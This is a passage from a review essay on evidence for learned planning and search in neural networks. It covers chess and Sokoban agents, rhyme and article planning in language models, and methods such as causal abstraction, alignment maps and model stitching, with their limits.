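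*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves, and its accuracy was low for the seventh, though still higher than on an untrained network. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also carried information back from later moves, and it responded to similar patterns of destinations whether they came early or late in the sequence. This is evidence against the idea that the network memorized a separate rule for each situation.

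Cruz also tested positions in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good first moves, each leading to a different line of play. Interfering with the third move's destination in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. Cruz concluded that Leela considers several sequences. This is the best evidence of comparison in these chess studies, but it has a simpler explanation. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one move raises the probability of the others. The result shows that each first move gets support from its own continuation, but this could happen without a separate step in which Leela compares the two lines. Cruz acknowledged that the experiments could not settle whether Leela was truly planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

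### When the look-ahead is right and the move is wrong

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solved, while Sandmann and colleagues looked for puzzles that it solved internally but then got wrong. Sandmann's group adapted the logit lens, which shows which move a network would choose if its remaining layers added nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output.

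The experiments on future squares showed similar but somewhat smaller effects for these puzzles, and a probe could still identify the third move up to 79 per cent of the time. So the look-ahead seemed to be working, but something in the last layers overrode it. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involved sacrificing material, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead.

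Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, contributed to the mistakes. They tested this by changing Leela's internal activity near the end of its computation to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more with the change but failed 129 that it had previously solved. This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the mistakes, although the researchers did not trace how the network implements it.

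Two other results show how the network differs from the search it learned from. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, Leela's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so choosing between the two by those estimates would have avoided the mistake. Search in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense includes selecting the best candidate, and the network failed to do that here even though it had the necessary information.

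In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found an even simpler mistake in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture. A program that searched just one move ahead would have found the checkmate.

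To find the cause, Lin and colleagues imitated the network's layers with more readable components and traced which of them affected each move. One component, which marked squares defended by the opponent's rook, was inactive on h7. When the researchers activated it there, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent, as expected if the network treated the pawn there as defended. The poor choice involved White's pawn on g2, which was irrelevant to the checkmate. When the researchers suppressed the component that detected this pawn, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6 per cent.

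Across many positions, only about 7 per cent of the components that mattered most for either of the two leading moves mattered most for both. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. The small overlap shows that the network computes support for each move largely separately. Its design encourages this, because its final stage scores a move using only the squares where the piece starts and lands. This separation is compatible with search, but also with recognizing good moves without searching.

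Changing the starting position is a test closer to the rule changes in the counter game. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another network that learned from Stockfish and chooses moves without search. In Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions, the network adapted to some extent but played worse than engines that search, which places it between Players A and B.

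### How a network plans to push boxes

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small maze and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this game by reward alone, without giving it a model of the game or a search program. They expected a planner to cope with new puzzles, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time, and their network did all three. It solved more puzzles when they made it wait a few steps before its first move, so that its layers ran more often.

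The network therefore meets Garfinkel's requirement that a planner can improve its decisions by thinking for longer. But Guez and colleagues argued from the network's behaviour, and extra time might help for other reasons, such as by letting information spread across the maze. Later studies of networks with the same design looked for plans inside them.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs formed a map of the network's predicted route, often before it had made a move. The map became more accurate as the network ran for longer. To test whether the network used the map, they built puzzles with a short route and a longer one. When they added the pattern for the longer route to the network's internal activity, it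 often took that route instead.

Bush and colleagues also described cases in which the network first marked a direct route, then replaced it with a workable one before moving. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, which their standard for planning requires. This evidence comes from inspecting examples, so it is less systematic than the evidence that plans influence moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network of this design that they had trained. They could read its future moves about 50 steps in advance, and changing the stored plan changed what it did. At the start of a puzzle, the network sometimes walked in circles, although every step reduced its reward. It did this less when the researchers gave it extra time to compute, so it seems to have circled to gain time.

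In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the mechanism that builds the plans. The network has several grids of numbers that cover the maze, and some of these grids stand for pushing a box in a particular direction. A high number on a square means that a box there should go in that direction. The network builds a plan in roughly this way:

1. Activity starts at the boxes and at the targets.
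2. Learned weights extend it by one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights reflect where a push would move a box, so they act as part of a model of the game.
3. If a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value appears there. The same weights carry this value back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets an alternative develop.
4. When paths compete, the one with the stronger activity survives.

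In a simplified example, a box stands on square 2 of a corridor and its target is square 7, so the player must push it right from squares 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The network marks squares 2 and 6 first, then 3 and 5, and the two halves of the path meet at 4. If there were a wall at 5, the negative value would spread back through 4 and 3, and a path that turned off earlier could replace this one.

This network's method is much closer to search than anything researchers have traced in Leela. The network generates alternative paths, the strength of their activity works as an evaluation, and competition selects one. It doesn't perfectly fit Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, because it plans for each box separately and does not represent the whole maze as it would look after a series of pushes. A standard search program would do so, and would detect if one box was going to block another. Whether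 the network counts as searching under that definition depends on whether "predicted outcomes" can be the outcomes for single boxes. It meets Bush and colleagues' standard more easily, since that standard doesn't specify how a network must predict consequences.

Taufeeque and colleagues also adapted their network to puzzles much larger than those it had trained on, and it still formed usable plans. This is some evidence that it uses a general procedure, as one would expect if the same weights extend a path anywhere on the board. But the forgotten chess puzzles are a reason to doubt that a correct plan always determines the move. Although the interventions in Sokoban show that plans influence moves, other influences could still outweigh them in unusual positions.

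### What the claims of planning rest on

Ruoss and colleagues argue from behaviour that their network approximates a search algorithm, and Guez and colleagues argue from behaviour that theirs plans. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* also relies on behaviour when it presents a position as an example of long-term planning. By Bush and colleagues' standard, such claims are still hypotheses. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' network may also look ahead, because it is about as strong as Leela and has a similar design. That is a good reason to examine the network, but Guest and Martin warned against inferring a shared mechanism from similar performance.

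The claims about Leela and the later claims about Sokoban networks are based on evidence about the networks' internal workings. Interventions on Leela support the claim that it takes future moves into account when choosing a move in difficult puzzles, but the evidence that it compares lines of play is weaker. There is good evidence that plans guide the Sokoban networks' behaviour, and a partial account of how the networks build and revise those plans.

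Replacing a search program with a network shows only that the two give similar answers, so none of this evidence comes from the replacement itself. The case for planning is strongest for the Sokoban networks, even though they learned from reward and had no search program to imitate.

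## 2025 and 2026: language models that settle on a later word in advance

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents a possible rhyme before it begins a rhyming line, and that this influences the words leading up to the rhyme. They found this by building more readable imitations of parts of the model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it could instead improvise the line and find a rhyme only at the end.

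### How a replacement model works

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and blocks of artificial neurons, which process the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing which neurons are active explains little. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, address this problem in five steps.

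1. They train a substitute for the blocks of neurons, made of millions of new units called features. Training rewards the substitute for reproducing each block's output and penalizes it for using many features at once. The resulting features often respond to one recognizable thing, such as a particular word. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
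2. They put the substitute in place of the blocks and keep the original attention layers. The result is the replacement model.
3. For one chosen prompt, they measure how far each substituted output misses the original and add the difference back as an error term. They also fix the attention layers to move information exactly as they did in the original.
4. They draw a graph of influences among the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. They then remove the parts that matter least and group similar features by hand.
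5. They return to the original model, strengthen or suppress a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The strength of each arrow in the graph is the activity of the feature it comes from, multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with activity 2 and weight 3 contributes 6, and another with activity 4 and weight −1 contributes −4, so the feature they both point to receives 2.

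Step 2 replaces components, as Pylyshyn's thought experiment did. Pylyshyn assumed that his chips performed the same function as the neurons, but Ameisen and colleagues use an imperfect substitute to form a hypothesis about the original model.

The replacement's measured accuracy depends on the test. On a small 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. These were fairly hard cases, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they report an average error of 21.7 per cent in reproducing the blocks' outputs. Small errors in early layers can also grow in later ones.

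After step 3 the outputs match exactly, but only because of the error terms. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls this corrected version a local replacement model, to distinguish it from the full one in step 2. Suppose a part of the original squares its input, while the substitute doubles the input and adds 1. If the input is 3, the original gives 9 and the substitute gives 7, so an error term of 2 makes them agree. If an experimenter raises the input to 5, the original gives 25, but the corrected substitute gives 13 because the error term is still 2.

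Even a substitute that needed no correction might reach the same outputs by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". When they used a separate substitute for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. Their preferred substitute, in which one feature can contribute to all later layers, reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model contains the chain, the shorter graph misrepresents the model's causal structure.

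The evidence about the original model therefore comes mainly from step 5. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. Some of these checks cannot fail, because the experimenters hold part of the model fixed while making the change, so they give most weight to changes in what the model writes. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

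### The rabbit at the line break

In the same work as the addition study, Lindsey and colleagues used this method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They asked for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Much of the activity relevant to choosing "rabbit" occurred at the line break, before the second line began. Features on the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of the final word. The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the last word to favour "rabbit".

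Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. Suppressing the features for the sound and the candidate words, or adding features for other words, strongly affected the probabilities of the last word. In one experiment they suppressed the features for both candidates and added a "green" feature they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

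The candidates affected the earlier words in the line as well as the last one. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activated features associated with comparisons, which helped to produce "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit", without the comparison.

They added the "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. A poem about moonlight that had ended in "night" now ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit", or with a green meadow, although neither "rabbit" nor "green" rhymes with "light". In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the features represented the idea of the animal as well as the word.

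Adding a feature shows what the model can do with an early representation of a word. Suppressing a feature that is already active is better evidence of what the model normally does, and the detailed suppression results come from the carrot couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had improvised the other half or the substitute model lacked the right features.

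### Separating planning from improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea behind the rhyme study into a general test. They looked for internal features that favour a particular later token. Suppressing such a feature early must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the text. If a feature favours the later token but affects the output only just before that token appears, they call it improvisation. They label ambiguous cases "can't say", such as when the later token is already in the prompt or suppression makes the output nonsensical.

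They gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. Features for the sound of the word and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", made "habit" more likely, but affected the output only at the last word. So the two models wrote acceptable rhymes to the same line, apparently in different ways.

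The same small model did meet the conditions on some of the 60 programming problems in a set that it could solve. One problem was to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. The model used the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature that favoured the "2", the model departed from the formula before its first bracket and instead wrote a faulty program that called itself.

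They interpret this as the model opening the bracket because it planned to write the "2". That seems doubtful, because the earliest feature responsible was in the first layer, on the word "find" in the prompt, which is a strange place for a decision about how a formula will end. Suppressing it may have removed something else that the model needed to recall the formula. The test shows that a feature which favours a later token also affects earlier ones, but not that it does so because they lead to the later token.

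Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that most earlier work looked inside models for a goal but not for reasoning directed at that goal. A probe could predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though such a model would have no need to plan. They therefore count a representation of a later word as planning only if it causes the model both to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits it, which they call backward planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, but this representation probably isn't why it writes "is" next, since "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

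They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural completion is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. On a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

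Suppressing the features for "accountant" and similar nouns made models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Multiplying their activity by five corrected many failures, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", which is more common in English and which the models seem to produce by default. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the noun features favoured "an" directly. The effect became much weaker when they stopped the noun features from affecting other features, so the noun features worked partly through others that specifically favoured "a" or "an".

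### Rhymes in many models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They avoided the cost of training a substitute by using averages. Their 1,050 first lines belong to ten groups with different rhyming sounds. To turn a "sick" rhyme into a "pain" rhyme, they compute

v = 1.5 × (average activity for "pain" lines − average activity for "sick" lines)

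at one token near the end of the first line, and add v to the model's activity at that token on a new prompt. They call this steering. In one example, the first line ended in "brick" and Gemma2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". After steering, it preferred "sun and rain" to "every trick", so the change began before the rhyming word.

When Maar and colleagues changed the activity at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one. This result alone is weak evidence of planning, because that word is the one to be rhymed, and altering its representation may be much like giving the model a different prompt. A model that improvised, looking back at that word only when it needed a rhyme, would also produce the new one.

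Their second test is more informative. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what remained. If a line was written to lead up to its rhyme, the model should often restore a word with the right sound, even without the first line. All the models did this more often than chance. The subject of the poem could explain part of the result, since a line about birds is likely to end in "wing" or "sing" anyway. But when they kept the same first lines and steered the model towards a different rhyme, the resulting second lines led to the new sound about as often. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters.

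Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about couplets. They generated 985 first lines and found that the largest Qwen-3 model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. Near the end of the second line, its attention layers carried the rhyming sound forward from the end of the first. When they changed the sound features, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and some of the words before the rhyme also changed. But a model steered towards the new rhyme was no more likely to produce it after the changed words than after the original ones. So they found forward planning but little sign of backward planning.

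The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could still take the rhyme from there, and a small contribution from the second line would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so they could detect weaker preparation. Their result supports the claim that some preparation is common, but not that models generally choose a rhyme first and build the whole line around it. Nainani and colleagues' negative result for Gemma-2-2B concerns only one couplet, and their criteria require suppression to change the very next token, so they could miss a plan that affects only later words.

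### Where the rhyme is kept

In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui asked whether open models also store the rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do. They trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from each model's activity at that point. In the larger models, these probes did much better than similar probes on ordinary text, which could hardly predict anything eight tokens ahead. If a successful probe were enough to show a plan, all of these larger models would have a plan at the line break.

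They then tested whether the models used this information. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", and copied its activity at a single token from the second run into the first. When the copied activity affected the rhyme, the model continued as if the first line had ended in "fear", for example with "and hoped that someone would appear". This table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they copied the activity in all layers at once.

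| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Of the 14 models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. The others kept using the rhyme word itself. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Copying everything at the line break in the best single layer changed the rhyme in 63 per cent of lines. Copying only what five attention heads brought there from the rhyme word changed it in 57 per cent, so these heads seem to account for most of the line break's effect on the rhyme.

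Each percentage comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the confidence interval for the 63 per cent figure runs from 48 to 78. But the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is much larger than this uncertainty, and Ma and Rui found the same pattern using steering on a larger set of lines. Maar and colleagues also found strong effects at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

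These results weaken the case for planning in most open models. A poet who keeps looking back at the last word of the previous line remembers what the new line must rhyme with, but may not have chosen a word yet. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiment changed the rhyming sound but did not show that the model had settled on a particular word. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearer case of planning because its features stood for the specific words "rabbit" and "habit", neither of which was in the prompt.

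### Candidates without a known comparison

Claude 3.5 Haiku had a plan in Taufeeque and colleagues' thin sense, if a plan can consist of a single future action. It represented a word before writing it, and this representation shaped the words leading up to that word. The larger Qwen-3 models did the same over a shorter distance when they chose "an" before "accountant".

Search also requires comparing candidates by their predicted outcomes. The carrot couplet comes closest to showing this. The model had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and suppressing one let the other determine the line. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering multiple possibilities in advance, but they did not trace a step that predicted how the line would turn out with each word and used those predictions to choose. The model may have chosen "rabbit" only because the features for that word were more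 active from the start. Every language model gives different probabilities to several possible next tokens, and people don't call that search.

None of the five studies reports a predicted outcome that changes the plan, as a wall did in the Sokoban network. Nainani and colleagues test for one later token at a time, Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui track rhyming sounds, and Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the context suits a word that the model has already represented. Planning therefore remains unproven in all five by the standard of Bush and colleagues, which also requires evaluation. Researchers could look for evaluation in poems by using first lines whose most obvious rhyme is hard to work into a sensible second line. The model would be evaluating candidates by their consequences if the feature for that rhyme became active and then faded before the second line began, but stayed active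 when researchers blocked whatever represented the difficulty.

A sceptic can go further and deny that the early features are plans even in the thin sense. On this reading, a "rabbit" feature works like a topic. Once active, it makes words that go with rabbits more likely, including "starving" and eventually "rabbit" itself, just as mentioning a rabbit in the prompt would. The features do seem to be ordinary word features. Hanna and Ameisen found that theirs represented the planned word in general, with no special connection to planning, and the "green" feature from the rhyme study responded to the word "green" in many contexts. The line that ended in "hare" also fits this reading.

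But a topic can come up anywhere in a line, while the added word in the rhyme study usually came at the end. The choice of article is harder for the sceptic to explain, because "an" is no more related to accountants than to umbrellas and is correct only because of the sound that follows. A model that writes "an" because it represents "accountant" is choosing one word to fit a later one.

The sceptic can still say that the model has learned a separate link from each common noun to its article. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal, with different mechanisms for articles and couplets. Changing the vocabulary would help to test the sceptic's explanation, much as changing the rules did in the counter game. A prompt could explain that people who handle financial records are now called "oblicks". A model that works back from the sound of the coming word should still write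 "an" before "oblick", while a model that relies on stored links would have no link for the new noun.

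## 2021 to 2026: how much a match with an algorithm proves

The rhyme studies tested single steps, such as whether a model represents a word before writing it. The claim that a network runs a planning algorithm is much stronger, because it requires some of the network's internal states to correspond to the algorithm's variables and affect one another as those variables do. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to test such claims, based on a theory called causal abstraction.

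### Swapping a partial sum

Their example is a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. It might work out a + b first and then add c. To test this, researchers choose a place in the network that might hold the partial sum.

1. They run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3). The partial sum is 3 and the answer is 6.
2. They run it on (4, 5, 6), where the partial sum is 9.
3. They run it on (1, 2, 3) again but set the partial sum to 9. The answer is now 9 + 3 = 12.
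4. They do the same to the network. They record the activity at the chosen place while it processes (4, 5, 6), copy it into that place while the network processes (1, 2, 3), and check whether the answer is 12.

This swap is called an interchange intervention. A single success proves little, because the chosen place might hold something else that gives the same answer.

| What the place holds | Answer to (1, 2, 3) after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after copying from (7, 1, 2) |
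|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 4 |
| a only | 9 | 12 |
| the whole sum | 15 | 10 |

Only the second swap can distinguish a + b from b + c. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs to try. For larger problems, researchers sample pairs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues prefer this test to a probe because a probe can find information that the network never uses. They applied it to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The better network was right 88 per cent of the time, and its internal states partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The other was right 46 per cent of the time and showed no such match.

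A network may spread a variable across several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds p = a + b + c, another holds q = a + b − c, and the network reads its answer from p. For the input (1, 2, 3), p is 6 and q is 0. For (4, 5, 6), p is 15 and q is 3. Replacing a + b in the first input's run with its value from the second should change the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. Copying only p gives 15, and copying only q leaves the answer at 6. But a + b equals (p + q)/2, and c equals (p − q)/2. Researchers can therefore convert p and q into these two quantities, replace a + b, and convert back, which gives p = 12.

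*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a method that trains such a translation, called an alignment map, so that as many swaps as possible succeed.

### Swaps and states that did not occur

Chalmers had answered Putnam's rock argument by requiring a program's transitions to hold even for states that never occurred. Interchange interventions meet much of this requirement. The inputs 1 and 2 never produce a partial sum of 9 in an ordinary run, so the swap tests a combination that would not otherwise occur. If researchers try every pair of inputs, they test every possible partial sum with every value of c.

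However, the copied activity always comes from a real input. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, this form of the test covers only interventions built from activity that the network's inputs produce. A network could pass every swap and still behave differently from the algorithm if damage put it into a state that no input produces. This gap is modest because Chalmers's condition also covers only physical states to which the mapping assigns a formal state.

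The two conditions differ more in what counts as a part. Chalmers required each part of the program to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. An alignment map can mix all the neurons in a layer, and in the example above a + b and c share the same two neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under intervention doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Dropping the requirement for separate regions is reasonable for trained networks, which often spread information over many neurons, but it brings back a version of Putnam's problem.

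### When the map does the work

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under five assumptions, that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task.

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Each layer is in a different state for every input, so it loses no information about the input.
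3. In every layer, at least one state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that the third may fail in theory. They also prove that the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers with unlimited numerical precision.

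The adding network shows roughly how such a match is possible. Suppose it works out b + c first, but its state still distinguishes all 1,000 inputs. A map can then act like a table with 1,000 rows that assigns each state the right value of a + b. When a swap sets this value to 9 and leaves c at 3, the map has to translate the result back into a state from which the network will answer 12. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The network passes the test without ever adding a to b, because the map supplies that step. Chalmers had used a similar trick with a machine that kept a complete record of its inputs.

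Sutter and colleagues found some of these maps in practice. In one task, a small network takes four objects as input and outputs whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. With linear maps, which only multiply by fixed numbers and add, the match with the obvious algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With more flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even an untrained network with random weights matched the algorithm on more than 80 per cent of swaps in this yes-or-no task.

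They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible maps, the algorithm matched untrained models perfectly, and it also matched two small models that never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because its fifth assumption requires the network to perform the task.

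The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. One algorithm for the four-object task copies the first object and leaves the rest to a final step. No map matched this algorithm on much more than half of the swaps, probably because even the most flexible maps were too limited. In the sentence task, a map trained with one set of names failed when the test used different names.

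### Many explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without unrestricted maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network so small that they could list its possible explanations. The network computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many formulas give this result. One checks that at least one input is true but not both, while another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

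The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole task by themselves. They found 85. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, which gave 45,543 interpretations in total. They then took two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange test for the algorithms' variables. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network, and both algorithms fitted perfectly. These placements assigned variables directly to neurons, so a ban on complicated alignment maps would not have excluded them.

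As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

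The task makes these numbers unusually large. Apart from small random variations, "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so few observations could rule out an interpretation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the question to pretrained language models answering ordinary questions. It reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

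Several explanations of one network can also be true together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) mentions a study of the language model Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways produced the answer at the same time. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

Separately trained networks can differ too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks that always report correctly whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. In each network, the researchers looked for the smallest set of units whose activity, when copied from another input, changed the answer as expected more than 90 per cent of the time. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

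A claim about planning often doesn't require singling out one explanation. If every explanation that passes the tests includes a step that compares the consequences of different moves, the network compares consequences, even if researchers can't agree which neurons do it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* takes a similar approach to measuring integrated information, certifying a claim only if it holds for every set of transition rules still compatible with the data. None of the studies of planning in chess, Sokoban or language models checked its conclusion against all the explanations that passed its tests.

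### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear maps can create a match that isn't there. Allowing only linear maps had been a natural response to the 2025 theorem. The paper begins with an imaginary network that makes verbs agree with singular or plural subjects. The network also contains a neuron that records the subject's gender, but no later part of the network uses that neuron.

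Suppose a network has a gender neuron that is at −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". A verb neuron produces "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive, and it is at −1 for both subjects. We can describe the two neurons by u, the gender value, and v, the verb value minus the gender value. For "the man", u is −1 and v is 0. If we copy u = 1 from "the woman", keep v at 0 and convert back to neuron values, the verb neuron moves to v + u = 1, and the network writes "are" after "the man". Gender appears to control the verb, but only because the map defines v using the gender value.

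Sutter, Yao and colleagues found maps of this kind in real language models. They call the result a parasite feature, because it joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that can change the output. In one experiment, they looked for the step of carrying a one in Llama 3.1 8B. The model gives 91 for 27 + 64, which requires a carry. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Maps that only rotate the model's activity could not make such swaps work reliably, but slightly more flexible linear maps could.

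They then removed the two directions the map had used. Without them the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent normally and about the same when they removed random directions. So the model hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add. They could also use the information about carrying to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which no ordinary method of addition would do.

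Removing part of a network is a useful check because it tests what the network normally relies on, while a swap may show only what someone can make it do. The check is not conclusive, since a network sometimes compensates for a missing part. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove that pure rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions, so using a narrower class of maps reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

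### Joining the halves of two networks

Researchers have also compared networks through model stitching, in which they replace the early layers of one network with those of another. As *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains, they usually leave both halves unchanged and train only a small adapter between them. If the combined network performs well, one might conclude that the new layers represent much the same information as the layers they replaced. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), earlier researchers drew this kind of conclusion after stitching networks trained on the same task with little loss of accuracy.

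Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that the conclusion does not follow. They successfully stitched together networks with very different biases. They also joined networks trained on other tasks and kinds of data to networks that classify handwritten digits or photographs. Even clustered random noise could replace the early layers.

The noise result is easier to understand if we imagine one cluster for each digit. The adapter only has to map the cluster for 7 to activity that the later layers treat as a 7. The combined network then gives the right label, even though its first half contains nothing about the shape of a 7. *How not to Stitch Representations* adds that the answers can still be right when the adapter produces activity very unlike anything the second network normally receives.

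Stitching is therefore a looser replacement than Pylyshyn's chips, because an adapter is trained to produce the right final answers, not to preserve local inputs and outputs. If someone stitched two chess networks together and the combined network played well, this would not show that both original networks looked ahead.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) interprets successful stitching more narrowly, as showing that one network's states contain the information the task needs in a form that the chosen type of adapter can use. The result therefore depends on how much the adapter can do, just as a match found with an alignment map depends on how much the map can do.

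*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a stricter method that accounts for input changes that a network ignores. For example, changing a cow's colour should not affect a network that recognizes cows by shape, but it may affect one that relies on colour. The method can distinguish networks that use different cues. It also makes the combined network much less likely to exploit cues that neither original network learned to use.

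### Reasons for restricting the map

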